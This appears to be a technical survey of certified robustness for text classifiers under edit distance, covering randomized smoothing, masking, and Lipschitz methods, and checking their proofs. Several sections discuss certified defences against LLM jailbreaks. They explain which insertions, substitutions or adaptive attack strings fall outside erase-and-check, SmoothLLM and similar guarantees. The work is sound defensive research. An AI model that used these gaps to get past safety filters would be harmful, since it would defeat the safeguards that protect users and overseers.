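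The smallest ball is therefore a poor guide to a typical one when the length is fixed. These results apply to words whose symbols are independent and equally likely, unlike those in real files and sentences. For example, a file with long stretches of zero bytes has far fewer runs than a random file of the same length.

### Counting exactly with an automaton

One can count the members of a Levenshtein ball without listing them by using a *Levenshtein automaton*. For a given x and r, this is a finite-state machine that reads a word one symbol at a time and accepts the word exactly when it is within r edits of x. In *Fast String Correction with Levenshtein-Automata*, Schulz and Mihov showed how to build one in time proportional to the length of x, for any fixed r.

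The table used to compute edit distance helps explain the states. It has x down the side and the word being read along the top. Each new symbol adds a column, which holds the distances from what we have read so far to every prefix of x. The next column depends only on the current column and the next symbol, so we don't need to remember earlier columns or symbols.

When x = "aab" and r = 1, the beginnings "aba" and "baa" are both at distances 3, 2, 1 and 2 from the empty word, "a", "aa" and "aab", so the automaton can treat them as a single state. Adding b to either one gives a word in the ball, "abab" or "baab", and adding a gives a word outside it. After "bb", all four distances are 2, so no continuation can bring the distance down to 1, and the automaton can stop there.

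To count the sequences in the ball, we record how many prefixes lead to each state, update these counts one symbol at a time, and add up the counts in the accepting states at each length. Each sequence follows only one path, so we never count it twice. Symbols that do not occur in x all have the same effect, so one calculation covers them all, however large the vocabulary. *On the Levenshtein Automaton and the Size of the Neighbourhood* (Touzet, 2016) gives a counting algorithm that uses a variant of this automaton and runs in time linear in the length of x.

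However, the number of possible states grows quickly with r. *CERT-ED* describes the exact count as computationally demanding and instead uses the 2020 lower bound, which it reports is about one order of magnitude too low. The estimates above explain a gap of that size. Most texts rarely repeat a word immediately, so the true ball is about 2^r times the size of the Hamming ball, while the lower bound is about r + 1 times that size. At radius 6, the true ball is therefore about 64/7, or about 9, times as large as the lower bound.

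### Why enumeration fails for files

For bytes, q − 1 is 255. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues simplify the lower bound to 255^r, which leaves out the choice of where to make the edits, and get 10^308 classifier runs at a radius of 128 bytes. When they include the choice of positions, they put the number of files within that radius of a 10 KB input above 10^606.

The estimate of r + 1 times the Hamming ball is too low for this example because 128² is more than 10,000. Files lengthened by insertions have more places for the new bytes, so the lower bound is more than 300 times the Hamming ball instead of 129 times. The Hamming ball alone has about 10^604 members, so enumeration would be impossible even without insertions and deletions.

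An automaton can count the files in the ball without certifying the classifier. To certify by enumeration, we would still have to run the classifier on each file, unless we knew something about how its outputs vary across the ball.

### Certified cardinality

A certificate of radius 3 in Hamming distance is a different guarantee from one of radius 3 in Levenshtein distance, but the radius alone does not show the difference. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues therefore introduced *certified cardinality*, the number of sequences inside the certified ball. They modelled it on certified volume, which researchers use to compare certified regions of different shapes around images. Because the numbers are large, they report the base-10 logarithm. They also plot certified accuracy against this logarithm. At a value c, certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly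 and whose certified ball contains at least 10^c sequences.

This gives a common scale for comparing two methods on the same inputs with the same alphabet. Increasing the radius raises the logarithm much more than allowing more kinds of edit. For a 38-word text, going from radius 1 to radius 2 adds about 6 to the logarithm. Allowing insertions and deletions as well as substitutions adds about log10(r + 1) under the lower bound, which is less than 1 for any radius r up to 8. If two methods differ by several orders of magnitude on the same short text, the reason is almost certainly a difference in radius.

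A certificate that covers more sequences than another can still miss some that the other covers. For the 38-word text, the Hamming ball of radius 3 has about 145,000 times as many members as the Levenshtein ball of radius 2, but only the Levenshtein ball includes the texts an adversary can make by inserting one word.

Certified cardinality also barely reflects deletions. At radius 1, they account for at most 38 of the 3,870,368 members, or about 0.001%. A method that covered only insertions and substitutions would score nearly the same as one that also covered deletions, even though deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

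Comparing datasets is also difficult, because the same radius gives a larger number for longer texts. At radius 6, a text ten times as long has about 10^6 times as many sequences in its neighbourhood, which raises the base-10 logarithm by about 6. A larger vocabulary also increases the number, and Huang and colleagues note that vocabulary size is a property of the threat model. Their figure of 50,265 is the number of tokens RoBERTa recognises, while their adversary edits whole words separated by spaces. An adversary who can also invent words has a much larger alphabet, so the certified cardinality would be higher even with the same classifier and certified radius.

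## What do guarantees that cover only some operations leave out?

Researchers had certified text classifiers against some kinds of edit for several years before *RS-Del* covered the whole Levenshtein ball, and most certificates for text still cover only part of it. An attacker who knows which part a certificate covers will make edits outside that part, so the smallest edit that a method's proof does not cover is the useful thing to know about it.

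### Substitutions from a list

The earliest certificates let the adversary replace any number of words, but only with synonyms from a list the defender fixes for each word. If each of 40 words has four synonyms, this still allows 5^40 texts, or about 10^28. In 2019, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues certified all such combinations at once with interval bound propagation, which sends ranges of values through the network instead of single inputs. Ye, Gong and Liu used randomized smoothing for the same purpose in their 2020 method SAFER, with random synonyms as the noise.

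Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, object that SAFER draws every synonym with equal probability, although "excellent" is a closer substitute for "good" than "admirable" is. Their noise favours close synonyms, and their radius limits the sum of the synonyms' ranks. Replacing a word with its closest synonym adds 1 to the sum, the second closest adds 2, and so on. A radius of 200 for a 50-word text therefore covers replacing every word with any of its four closest synonyms.

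The smallest edit outside these guarantees is a single substitution that is not on the list. It could replace "good" with "bad", which should change a sentiment classifier's answer, or with the misspelling "goood", which should not. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object more generally that synonym certificates assume the defender knows how the adversary generates synonyms, which in practice the defender does not.

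### Masking, and why one inserted word defeats it

Zeng and colleagues' method, RanMASK, needs no list. It is a form of randomized smoothing that replaces a random share of the words with a mask symbol. Levine and Feizi had done the same with image pixels in 2020, calling it randomized ablation.

An appendix to *CluCERT* sets out the step from masking to a Hamming radius. Suppose a text x has n words and each copy keeps s of them. Let x′ be another text of n words that differs from x in d positions. Now use the same random choice of positions for both texts. If none of the d changed words is among the s visible ones, the two masked copies are identical and the base classifier gives them the same label. The probability of this is

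ρ = C(n−d, s) / C(n, s).

The two texts can get different votes only in the remaining cases, so the probability of any class changes by at most 1 − ρ. A class with confidence μ at x therefore keeps its majority at x′ if μ − (1 − ρ) > 1/2.

For a text of 40 words with 4 visible, the probability that a copy shows at least one changed word, 1 − ρ, is 0.10 for one changed word, 0.43 for five, 0.49 for six and 0.55 for seven. A confidence of 0.95 gives a certified radius of 5. A radius of 7 cannot be certified even if the vote is unanimous, because more than half of the copies might show a changed word. The new words can be anything, including misspellings and invented words.

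However, masking hides a word without removing its position. Every masked copy of a 40-word text has 40 entries, while every masked copy of a 41-word text has 41. No copy of one text can match a copy of the other, so ρ is zero and the argument gives no guarantee. Huang and colleagues state in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids any of the substitution-based certificates.

No proof can extend a masking certificate to insertions for every base classifier, because masking leaves the number of entries in a text unchanged. Suppose a base classifier answers "spam" when the number of entries, counting masks, is even and "not spam" when it is odd. Every masked copy of a text then gets the same answer, so the certified Hamming radius is as large as the masking rate allows, but inserting one word reverses the answer. Padding every text to a fixed length does not solve the problem, because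 an insertion at the front still shifts every later word. *RS-Del* avoids it by deleting words instead of masking them, so a 40-word text and a 41-word text can produce the same copy.

### Some insertions and deletions

A few methods allow the length to change, within limits. Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni published one in 2021 for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a numerical state from each word to the next. The user writes the permitted edits as rules and limits how often each rule may apply. One rule might delete a common word such as "the", another duplicate a word, and a third substitute a synonym. Many edited texts begin the same way, so the method computes the state for a shared beginning only once. It also replaces sets of possible states with ranges that contain them.

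This guarantee covers exactly what the rules can produce. Under the three rules above, the certified set for "a good film" includes "a good good film" but not "a not good film", although each is one insertion away.

*Text-CRS* is more ambitious. It offers a certificate for each of four operations on words: synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It treats a text as a row of n slots, each holding an *embedding*, the list of numbers that stands for a word inside the model. Blanks fill the unused slots of a short text, and the method cuts off a text that is too long. Every operation then becomes a change to some embeddings, a rearrangement of the slots, or both:

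- To delete a word, replace its embedding with a blank and move the blank to the end.
- To insert a word, put its embedding in the last slot, over whatever was there, and move it into place.

Each part has its own noise and radius. For deletion, the noise blanks each word with a fixed probability, and the radius is a number of words. For insertion, the noise adds random numbers to the embeddings, and the radius is a Euclidean distance between embeddings. In both cases the noise also shuffles the slots, and a second radius limits the total number of places the slots may move. An edit is certified only if it stays within both radii.

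Zhang and colleagues present their method as the first certified defence against insertion, deletion and reordering of words. That claim is too strong given the 2021 method for LSTMs, and their own comparison table lists four earlier methods, all restricted to small networks, as covering the same operations. They report an average certified accuracy of 90.2% over 24 combinations of operation, dataset and model, using the best noise level for each. Ordinary models average 91.22% without any attack. But the paper does not specify how many edits the 90.2% applies to, so we cannot read it as the share of texts guaranteed to be classified correctly after, say, one insertion.

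Their certified radii for deletion are small. For a text of n words, where n is more than about 30, and at the noise levels they use, their formula certifies δ deletions only if C(n, δ) is at most the ratio of the winning class's probability to the runner-up's. They draw 100,000 samples per text and set α to 0.001, so even a unanimous vote establishes a ratio of only about 14,500. For a news item of 43 words, the average in their AG's News data, C(43, 3) is 12,341 and C(43, 4) is 123,410, so the radius is at most three words. For a film review of 215 words, it is at most one.

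### Is the radius really zero?

Huang and colleagues left *Text-CRS* out of the experiments in *CERT-ED* because, they say, its certificates for insertion and deletion have radius 0 for any text longer than two words when converted to edit distance.

Their argument for deletion starts with a text that fills all n slots. Deleting its first word moves each of the other n − 1 words one place to the left and the blank n − 1 places to the right, for a total of 2(n − 1). The reordering radius in *Text-CRS* can never exceed n, even with a unanimous vote, so the certificate misses this deletion whenever n is greater than 2. Inserting a word at the front causes the same amount of movement. At any text length, some inserted words also fall outside the embedding radii that Zhang and colleagues report, because those radii are smaller than the greatest distance between two word embeddings.

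The arithmetic is correct, but for deletion it proves less than Huang and colleagues conclude, partly because it assumes a text with no blanks. If a text has 20 words in 100 slots, deleting the first word moves the slots by only 38 places in total, because the blanks are interchangeable. That total can be within the radius.

The deletion noise shuffles the whole text. After a complete shuffle every order is equally likely, whatever the order was before, so reordering the input has no effect on the vote. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to prove that their two radii can be combined. It also means that this smoothed classifier's true reordering radius is unlimited and that their published formula greatly understates it. The 2(n − 1) places of movement therefore have no effect, and only the blanking matters.

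For blanking noise, robustness to deletion can be proved directly. Let p be the probability that the noise blanks a given word, and let x′ be x with one word deleted. That word is blanked in a share p of the noisy copies of x, and these copies have the same distribution as the noisy copies of x′. If a share 1 − μ of the votes at x goes to other classes, then at most (1 − μ)/p of the votes at x′ does. With p = 0.7 and μ = 0.99, this bound is about 1.4%, so the prediction stands whichever word the adversary deletes. The *Text-CRS* classifier therefore resists arbitrary deletions, at least in texts that fit into the slots, although its published radii do not establish this.

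The criticism holds for insertion. Shuffling does not hide an inserted word, and the noise on the embeddings is too weak to mask it. In Zhang and colleagues' own results for their BERT classifier, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions when the inserted word is one of the five closest to the word it displaces, and about 11% when it is one of the fifty closest. For the LSTM, a radius of 0.2 covers about 7% of insertions from the three closest. Inserting one word with an unrelated meaning is enough to take the text outside the certified set, and an adversary can choose such a word.

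### Erasing tokens from a prompt

Work on language model prompts uses a simpler defence against insertions. The aim is to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Many known jailbreaks add a string of tokens to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) proposes *erase-and-check*, which uses a safety filter that classifies prompts as harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the prompt and on every version with up to d tokens erased, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them.

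The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose the filter flags a prompt P, and an attacker inserts at most d tokens to make P′. Erasing those tokens from P′ gives P, so P is one of the versions that the procedure checks.
2. The filter flags P, so the procedure labels P′ harmful.

The procedure uses the inverse ball, making deletions to undo the adversary's insertions. The proof involves no sampling or error probability, and its only assumption about the filter is that it flags the original request. The procedure's detection rate on attacked prompts is therefore at least as high as the filter's rate on the same prompts without the attack.

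The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may insert tokens, and Kumar and colleagues treat three cases. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, of which up to d = 20 may have been inserted, there are 21 versions if the attacker can only add tokens at the end, 1,811 if the attacker inserts one unbroken block anywhere, and more than 10^20 if the inserted tokens may be scattered. Scattered insertions require 166,751 checks even when d = 3.

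Kumar and colleagues name running time as the main limitation. They also report that accuracy on safe prompts falls as d grows, because each extra version is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one safe version in a thousand, independently each time, about 2% of safe prompts would trigger an alarm with 21 versions, and about 84% would with 1,811. Errors on similar prompts are not independent, so the real figures would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of versions.

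The guarantee also works in only one direction. It stops an attacker from making a harmful prompt look safe, but it doesn't stop someone from adding a harmful phrase to a safe prompt so that the system refuses it.

A single substitution or deletion in the request P is enough to fall outside the guarantee. If the attacker replaces a token of P, erasing tokens cannot restore the original. The nearest version that the procedure checks is P without that token, and the proof does not establish whether the filter flags it.

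### A guarantee that depends on the attack

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents SmoothLLM as a randomized defence against jailbreaking. It randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each of several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy and follows the majority. Its guarantee assumes that the attack string, the part that the attacker adds to a harmful request, is *k-unstable*, meaning that the jailbreak fails for every string of the same length at Hamming distance k or more from it. The Hamming distance here counts the characters that the defender changes, and the attacker's string can have any length and content. Unlike the other guarantees, this one does not establish that the outcome is constant over a ball around the prompt.

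Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, with attack strings from two published methods. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially but did not drop to zero at any threshold. One curve they fitted for Llama 2 levels off at 1.3%.

They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. A string is *(k, ε)-unstable* if a randomly altered copy with at least k changed characters in the string succeeds with probability at most ε. The chance α that a single copy defeats the attack is then at least

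(1 − ε) × Pr(at least k of the changed characters fall in the attack string).

If the copies are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance that at least half of them defeat the attack. In the paper's worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string. The defence changes 24 characters, of which 10 on average fall in the attack string. For k = 6 and ε = 0.05, α is at least about 0.93, and a vote over 10 copies stops the attack more than 99.9% of the time.

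That last figure is too optimistic if ε is an average over many attack strings, which is how Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every string succeeds on one altered copy in twenty, or that one string in twenty succeeds on every copy and the rest always fail. In the second case voting makes no difference, and the defence stops 95% of attacks however many copies it draws.

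The weaker assumption describes the tested attacks better, but the result remains a prediction about attacks that resemble them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that the more robust of their two attack methods needs a larger k for the same ε. They also assume the attacker cannot adapt the string to the random copies. The guarantee has no edit-distance radius within which it always holds. It fails for any string that still works after random changes, and an attacker can search for one.

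### Two certificates that count changed tokens

Two more recent certificates for language models use masking again. *CluCERT* has a language model pick the L most important words of the input, hides some of them at random, and fills the gaps with similar words. It then groups the resulting texts by meaning and takes the vote within the largest group. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep a random subset of the user's tokens and stop the model from attending to the rest. They leave the system prompt and the template around it intact because they assume the attacker cannot alter them.

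Neither *CluCERT* nor the guarantee from Cheng and colleagues covers edits that change a text's length. *CluCERT* counts only substituted tokens. Cheng and colleagues write that their adversary may substitute, insert or delete tokens, but their proof also uses Hamming distance, which counts only substitutions. Their masking also keeps each token's position number, so inserting a token at the front changes the number of every token after it. The masked copies then differ even when the inserted token is hidden.

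*CluCERT* does not securely cover a single substitution either. Its radius applies to the L selected words, but an attacker edits the full text before the selection, and one changed word could lead the language model to select different words. The proof also requires the filled-in copies of x and x′ to be identical whenever the changed words are hidden. That would be true if the filler depended only on the visible words, but *CluCERT* fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word. If the attacker has changed "good" to "bad", the gap might receive "excellent" in one text and "awful" in the other.

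*CluCERT* also enlarges the radius by multiplying 1 − ρ by a factor γ, which is at most 1. By definition γ is a worst case, but the method uses the model's confidence instead. This assumes that the votes are independent of which words the attacker changes, but an attacker picks the words that matter most to the votes. The average radius of 3.51 words that *CluCERT* reports for news topics is therefore an estimate of robustness, not a proven bound.

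The radii in Cheng and colleagues' paper have a plainer fault. Their theorem requires the gap between the top two classes to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof beneath it arrives at 2(1 − ρ), which is larger by exactly 1. The proof has it right. At their preferred setting the model sees 70% of the user's tokens, so one changed token is visible in 70% of the copies. A base classifier that reacts to that token loses the vote, and no certificate that treats the base classifier as a black box can rule this out. In general a radius of r requires ρ to be above one half, which gives these limits:

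| Share of tokens kept | Median certified radius reported | Largest radius that the proof allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |

Even the mistaken condition does not yield the reported numbers. With two classes, it amounts to requiring the share of dissenting votes to be below ρ. For eight changed tokens at 70%, ρ is at most 0.3^8, or 0.000066. Cheng and colleagues draw 100,000 samples with α = 0.001. Even a unanimous result on that many samples shows only that the dissenting share is below 0.000069, which is not enough to establish the condition.

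## Can a classifier be verified over the whole ball without sampling?

Deterministic methods avoid the sampling error of randomized smoothing, and they certify the classifier itself instead of a smoothed version of it. They can run the classifier on every member of the ball, work out what it does on a simpler region that contains the ball, or bound how much a single edit can change its scores. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried all three approaches on the same small text classifiers, using their own method, LipsLev, for the third.

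### Running the classifier on every neighbour

Enumeration gives the exact answer, and it is practical when the ball is small and the classifier is fast. Abad Rocamora and colleagues treated characters as symbols, converted capitals to lower case, and used networks with a single convolutional layer, which slides a short window along the text. The largest radius-1 ball had 33,742 members for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and 85,686 for AG-News. On a data-centre GPU, enumeration took 2 to 4 seconds on average for an SST-2 sentence and 15 to 29 seconds for an AG-News item. It took 16 to 20 minutes for each Fake-News article.

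They did not attempt radius 2. A text with 85,686 neighbours at radius 1 has about 3.7 billion at radius 2, so a check that took 30 seconds at radius 1 would take about two weeks.

### Enclosing the neighbours in a box

Interval bound propagation, which Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used against synonym substitutions, replaces the ball with a box that contains it. The network represents each character as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the box sets a lower and an upper limit on each number. Simple rules then compute limits on the output of each unit in the network. If a unit computes 2u − 3v, where u lies between 0 and 1 and v between 1 and 2, its output lies between 2·0 − 3·2 = −6 and 2·1 − 3·1 = −1. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns that range into the single value 0. If the lower limit on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper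 limit on every other class's score, the prediction is constant over the box, and therefore over the ball.

A box limits each position separately, so it cannot represent an edit budget, which limits how many positions change. Take a text of 100 a's, with embeddings a = 1 and b = 0, and a classifier that answers "yes" when the sum exceeds 50. One substitution lowers the sum to 99 at worst, so the answer stays "yes". But any of the 100 positions might change, so the box must allow the whole range from 0 to 1 at each. It therefore contains every text of 100 letters over this alphabet, including 100 b's, and is the same as the box for a hundred substitutions. The computed range for the sum is 0 to 100, which is too wide to certify the prediction. Synonym lists avoid this by keeping the range at each position narrow.

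Insertions and deletions cause a separate problem because they change the text's length, and a box for 100 characters cannot contain a text of 101. Padding does not solve this, for the same reason as with masking.

In 2019, Po-Sen Huang, Robert Stanforth and colleagues placed the box later in the network. They ran every text that one permitted substitution could produce through the first layers, up to the *pooling* step that combines all positions into a single fixed-length list, and put a box around the results. They permitted substitutions only between neighbouring keys on a keyboard, which gave at most 206 texts for SST-2 and 722 for AG-News. To cover several substitutions, they enlarged the box computed for one.

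Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended this method to insertions and deletions, which is possible because the pooled list has the same length for every text. Their version stops at radius 1 because stretching the box no longer works once the length can change. At that radius, the box has no advantage over enumeration. It has to process every neighbour through the first layers, which is nearly all the work of enumeration, and it gives a weaker result. In one AG-News setting, it verified 29.10% of texts in 31.5 seconds each, while enumeration took 29.1 seconds and gave the true figure, 62.07%.

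### Bounding the effect of one edit

The *margin* of a prediction is the winning class's score minus the score of a rival class. Suppose we can prove that no single edit moves the margin by more than G. For any two texts x and x′,

|margin(x) − margin(x′)| ≤ G × dist(x, x′).

A function with such a bound is *Lipschitz*, and G is a *Lipschitz constant*. If the margin at x is 3.7 and G is 1, the margin is still at least 0.7 after three edits, so the prediction doesn't change. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down, using the rival class that gives the smallest result. Once G is known, computing the certificate takes one run of the classifier, whatever the radius.

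The usual way to find G for a network is to bound each layer and multiply the bounds. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the short proof that the bounds multiply. If one function at most doubles distances and the next at most triples them, the two together multiply distances by at most six. The product can be much too large, because the inputs one layer stretches most may not be the ones the next layer stretches most.

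For text, the layers also need a distance that they can share. Levenshtein distance compares symbols, but after the first layer a text is a sequence of vectors, in which two entries can be nearly equal. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the *ERP distance* (edit distance with real penalty), which Lei Chen and Raymond Ng introduced in 2004. The same kind of table computes it, with different costs:

- Inserting or deleting a vector v costs its size, ‖v‖.
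- Replacing u with v costs the size of the difference, ‖u − v‖.

The size is an ℓp norm, which is the sum of the absolute values for p = 1, the Euclidean length for p = 2, and the largest absolute value for p = ∞. The distance from (3, 5) to (3, 1, 5) is 1, because the smallest edit that turns one into the other is inserting the 1.

If each symbol is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and p = ∞, every operation counts as 1 and the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance. Adding a zero vector counts as 0, so two different sequences can be at distance 0. The proof still holds because it uses only the triangle inequality, which the ERP distance satisfies.

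LipsLev then assigns a constant to each step of the network:

| Step | Constant |
|---|---|
| Embedding: replace each character with its vector e | M(E), the largest size of any e or of the difference between any two |
| Convolution: combine q neighbouring vectors, using a matrix K_j for the j-th place in the window | M(K) = ‖K_1‖ + … + ‖K_q‖ |
| ReLU | 1 |
| Pooling: add up the vectors at all positions | 1 |
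| Output: compute the margin of class y over class z from their weights w | ‖w_y − w_z‖, in the norm r for which 1/p + 1/r = 1 |

‖K_j‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix K_j can stretch a vector. The embedding constant covers all three operations, because an insertion or deletion contributes the size of one embedding and a substitution contributes the size of the difference between two. The convolution constant is a sum because each character appears once in each of the window's q places as the window slides past. G is the product of these constants.

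### A small case, and an error in the proof

Let the alphabet be {a, b}, with a embedded as 0.5 and b as −0.5. The largest difference between embeddings is 1, so M(E) = 1. The window has five places with weights 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, so M(K) = 1. At each position, the network adds half of one character's embedding to half of the embedding four places later, with zeros beyond both ends of the text. It then replaces negative results with zero and sums over all positions. Suppose the margin of "spam" over "not spam" is 2.25 minus this total. Then the output constant is also 1, and G = 1.

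| Text | First four windows | Middle windows | Last four windows | Total | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ababbaba | 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| ababaaba | 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| ababababa | 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 2.50 | −0.25 |

The margin for "ababbaba" is 1.25, so LipsLev certifies a radius of 1. Replacing the fifth letter with "a" gives "ababaaba" and lowers the margin by 0.75, which is within the bound. But inserting an "a" in the middle gives "ababababa" and lowers the margin by 1.5, so the label changes after one edit and the certificate is false.

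The constant 2.25 is there only to make the label change. LipsLev's output layer has no such term, but the constant cancels when we compare two margins. Without it, the insertion still changes the total by 1.5, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 1.

The error is in the step for convolutions. The proof treats the window's q positions separately and, for each one, uses the alignment of the two texts with the smallest distance, which puts a gap opposite the inserted letter. But as the window slides, the inserted letter reaches each position at a different output, so the gaps fall at different outputs. Each output sums over all the positions, so the proof must use the same alignment for all of them. In the example, the insertion changes how the letters on its left pair with the letters on its right, and the bound omits this effect. The proof is correct for substitutions because they create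 no gap.

A larger constant repairs the bound for networks with one convolutional layer. We can match the windows that lie mostly to the left of the insertion by their left ends and those mostly to the right by their right ends, leaving the middle one unmatched. Adding up the mismatches shows that place j contributes at most (1 + |j − s|) × ‖K_j‖, where s is the middle place. One insertion or deletion therefore moves the margin by at most (1 + ⌊q/2⌋) × G. The factor multiplying G is 3 for a window of five characters and 6 for a window of ten.

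The published radii therefore hold only against substitutions. A text is certainly safe against any single edit if its published radius is at least 3 or 6, depending on the window. This makes a large difference on Fake-News, where Abad Rocamora and colleagues report radii up to 10 for 1,000 articles. With p = 1, verified accuracy is 88.93% at distance 1 and 15.83% at distance 6. With a window of ten, only the 15.83% of articles verified at distance 6 are proven robust to any single edit, although many of the others are probably robust too.

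### Training for a small constant

A network trained in the usual way has a G so large that its certified radius is zero. On SST-2 with p = ∞, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained such a network to 89.0% clean accuracy, but its G was 2,850 and they could not verify any sentences.

They therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant throughout training, which keeps G at or below 1. The network can then certify a text only by producing a large margin for it. After training, they fold the divisions into the weights, so the finished model runs at its normal speed. They also refine the embedding constant for each text by considering only substitutions for characters that the text contains.

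The constraint sharply reduced clean accuracy on the same validation data, to 62.8%, and verified accuracy at distance 1 was 7.3%. A milder alternative is to penalize large G in the training objective. With p = ∞, a weak penalty left clean accuracy at 80.8%, but no sentence could be verified. The strongest penalty produced a network that gave almost the same output for every sentence, which made it easy to verify but useless as a classifier. Both clean and verified accuracy also fell when the networks grew from one convolutional layer to four.

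### What LipsLev verified

The main experiment covers AG-News, SST-2, Fake-News and the IMDB film reviews. The networks have one convolutional layer, 150-dimensional embeddings and a window of five characters for SST-2 or ten for the other datasets. Each figure is an average over three training runs, measured on the first 1,000 test inputs, or 50 for Fake-News because enumeration was slow.

Enumeration gives the exact robust accuracy at distance 1. At distance 2, the comparison is with Charmer, a character-level attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024. Charmer gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. For each dataset, the table gives the norm with which LipsLev verified the most texts at distance 1. All accuracies are percentages.

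| Dataset and norm | Clean accuracy | Distance 1, exact | Distance 1, box | Distance 1, LipsLev | Distance 2, under Charmer | Distance 2, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, p = 2 | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST-2, p = 1 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| Fake-News, p = 1 | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |
| IMDB, p = ∞ | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |

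Enumeration shows that 62.07% of AG-News texts are robust at distance 1, about 23 percentage points more than LipsLev verifies. The Charmer attack gives 62.20% at that distance, so it misses very little. If it is nearly as good at distance 2, the true figure there is close to 46%, and LipsLev verifies less than a third of that. The networks are much more robust than LipsLev's bound can show, so the weakness is mostly in the bound.

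In every setting, LipsLev's figure at distance 1 is below the exact one, so the totals show no sign of false certificates. The totals can't rule out false certificates for individual texts, though, because the many robust texts that LipsLev fails to certify could offset them.

LipsLev's advantage is speed. On AG-News with p = 2, it took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 7.3 for Charmer and 29.1 for enumeration. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe it as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than enumeration and the box method. But by their own average times, it is about 900 to 138,000 times faster than enumeration, which is three to five orders of magnitude.

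### Longer texts are easier to verify

Verified texts were longer on average than the rest. With p = 2 and distance 1, the average lengths in characters were:

| Dataset | Method | Not verified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | enumeration | 221.4 | 248.4 |
| AG-News | LipsLev | 228.0 | 258.9 |
| SST-2 | enumeration | 93.2 | 109.5 |
| SST-2 | LipsLev | 98.3 | 126.8 |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that changing one character tends to alter the meaning of a long text less than that of a short one. Another explanation is that the networks add up evidence over all positions, so a longer text can build up a larger margin, while the maximum effect of one edit stays the same. This may also explain the high figures for Fake-News, whose articles are much longer than AG-News items.

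### The comparison with random deletion

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran *RS-Del*, which takes a vote over copies of the text with randomly deleted characters, on the same networks. They used a deletion rate of 0.9, 1,000 samples to choose the label and 4,000 for the certificate, with α = 0.05. These are the results in percent for p = ∞:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, LipsLev | Clean accuracy, *RS-Del* | Distance 1, LipsLev | Distance 1, *RS-Del* |
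|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 65.23 | 51.77 | 32.33 | 2.57 |
| SST-2 | 63.95 | 57.11 | 14.68 | 21.98 |
| Fake-News | 100.00 | 80.67 | 85.33 | 69.33 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 6.90 | 31.37 | 0.90 |

LipsLev verified more texts than *RS-Del* on three of the four datasets. *RS-Del* verified more on SST-2, where it also led at distance 2 (3.78% to 0.99%). *RS-Del* took 0.6 to 2.2 seconds per text across all settings.

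The comparison puts *RS-Del* at a disadvantage. It normally uses a base classifier trained on texts with deletions, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied it to the networks they had trained for LipsLev and do not mention retraining. At a deletion rate of 0.9, a 240-character AG-News item shrinks to about 24 characters, and a network trained only on complete texts is unlikely to classify such fragments well.

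The IMDB figures are hard to interpret. Random guessing between two classes would score about 50%, so 6.90% suggests that the smoothed classifier either abstained or gave nearly every review the same wrong label. With p = 2, *RS-Del* beat LipsLev on IMDB by 33.67% to 8.67%, but *RS-Del*'s result had a standard deviation of 27 points across training runs.

Huang and colleagues conclude the opposite in *AdaptDel*, writing that LipsLev's accuracy and guarantees are significantly smaller than those of randomized smoothing. Their experiments do not include LipsLev, and the two papers' setups differ in nearly every other respect. Huang and colleagues use RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer, as their base classifier and train it for deletion. They also count edits in tokens instead of characters. One mistyped character can split a familiar word into several tokens, so it may count as several token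 edits. Replacing one long token with another is a single token edit but may take many character edits. A radius of 1 therefore covers different texts in the two papers.

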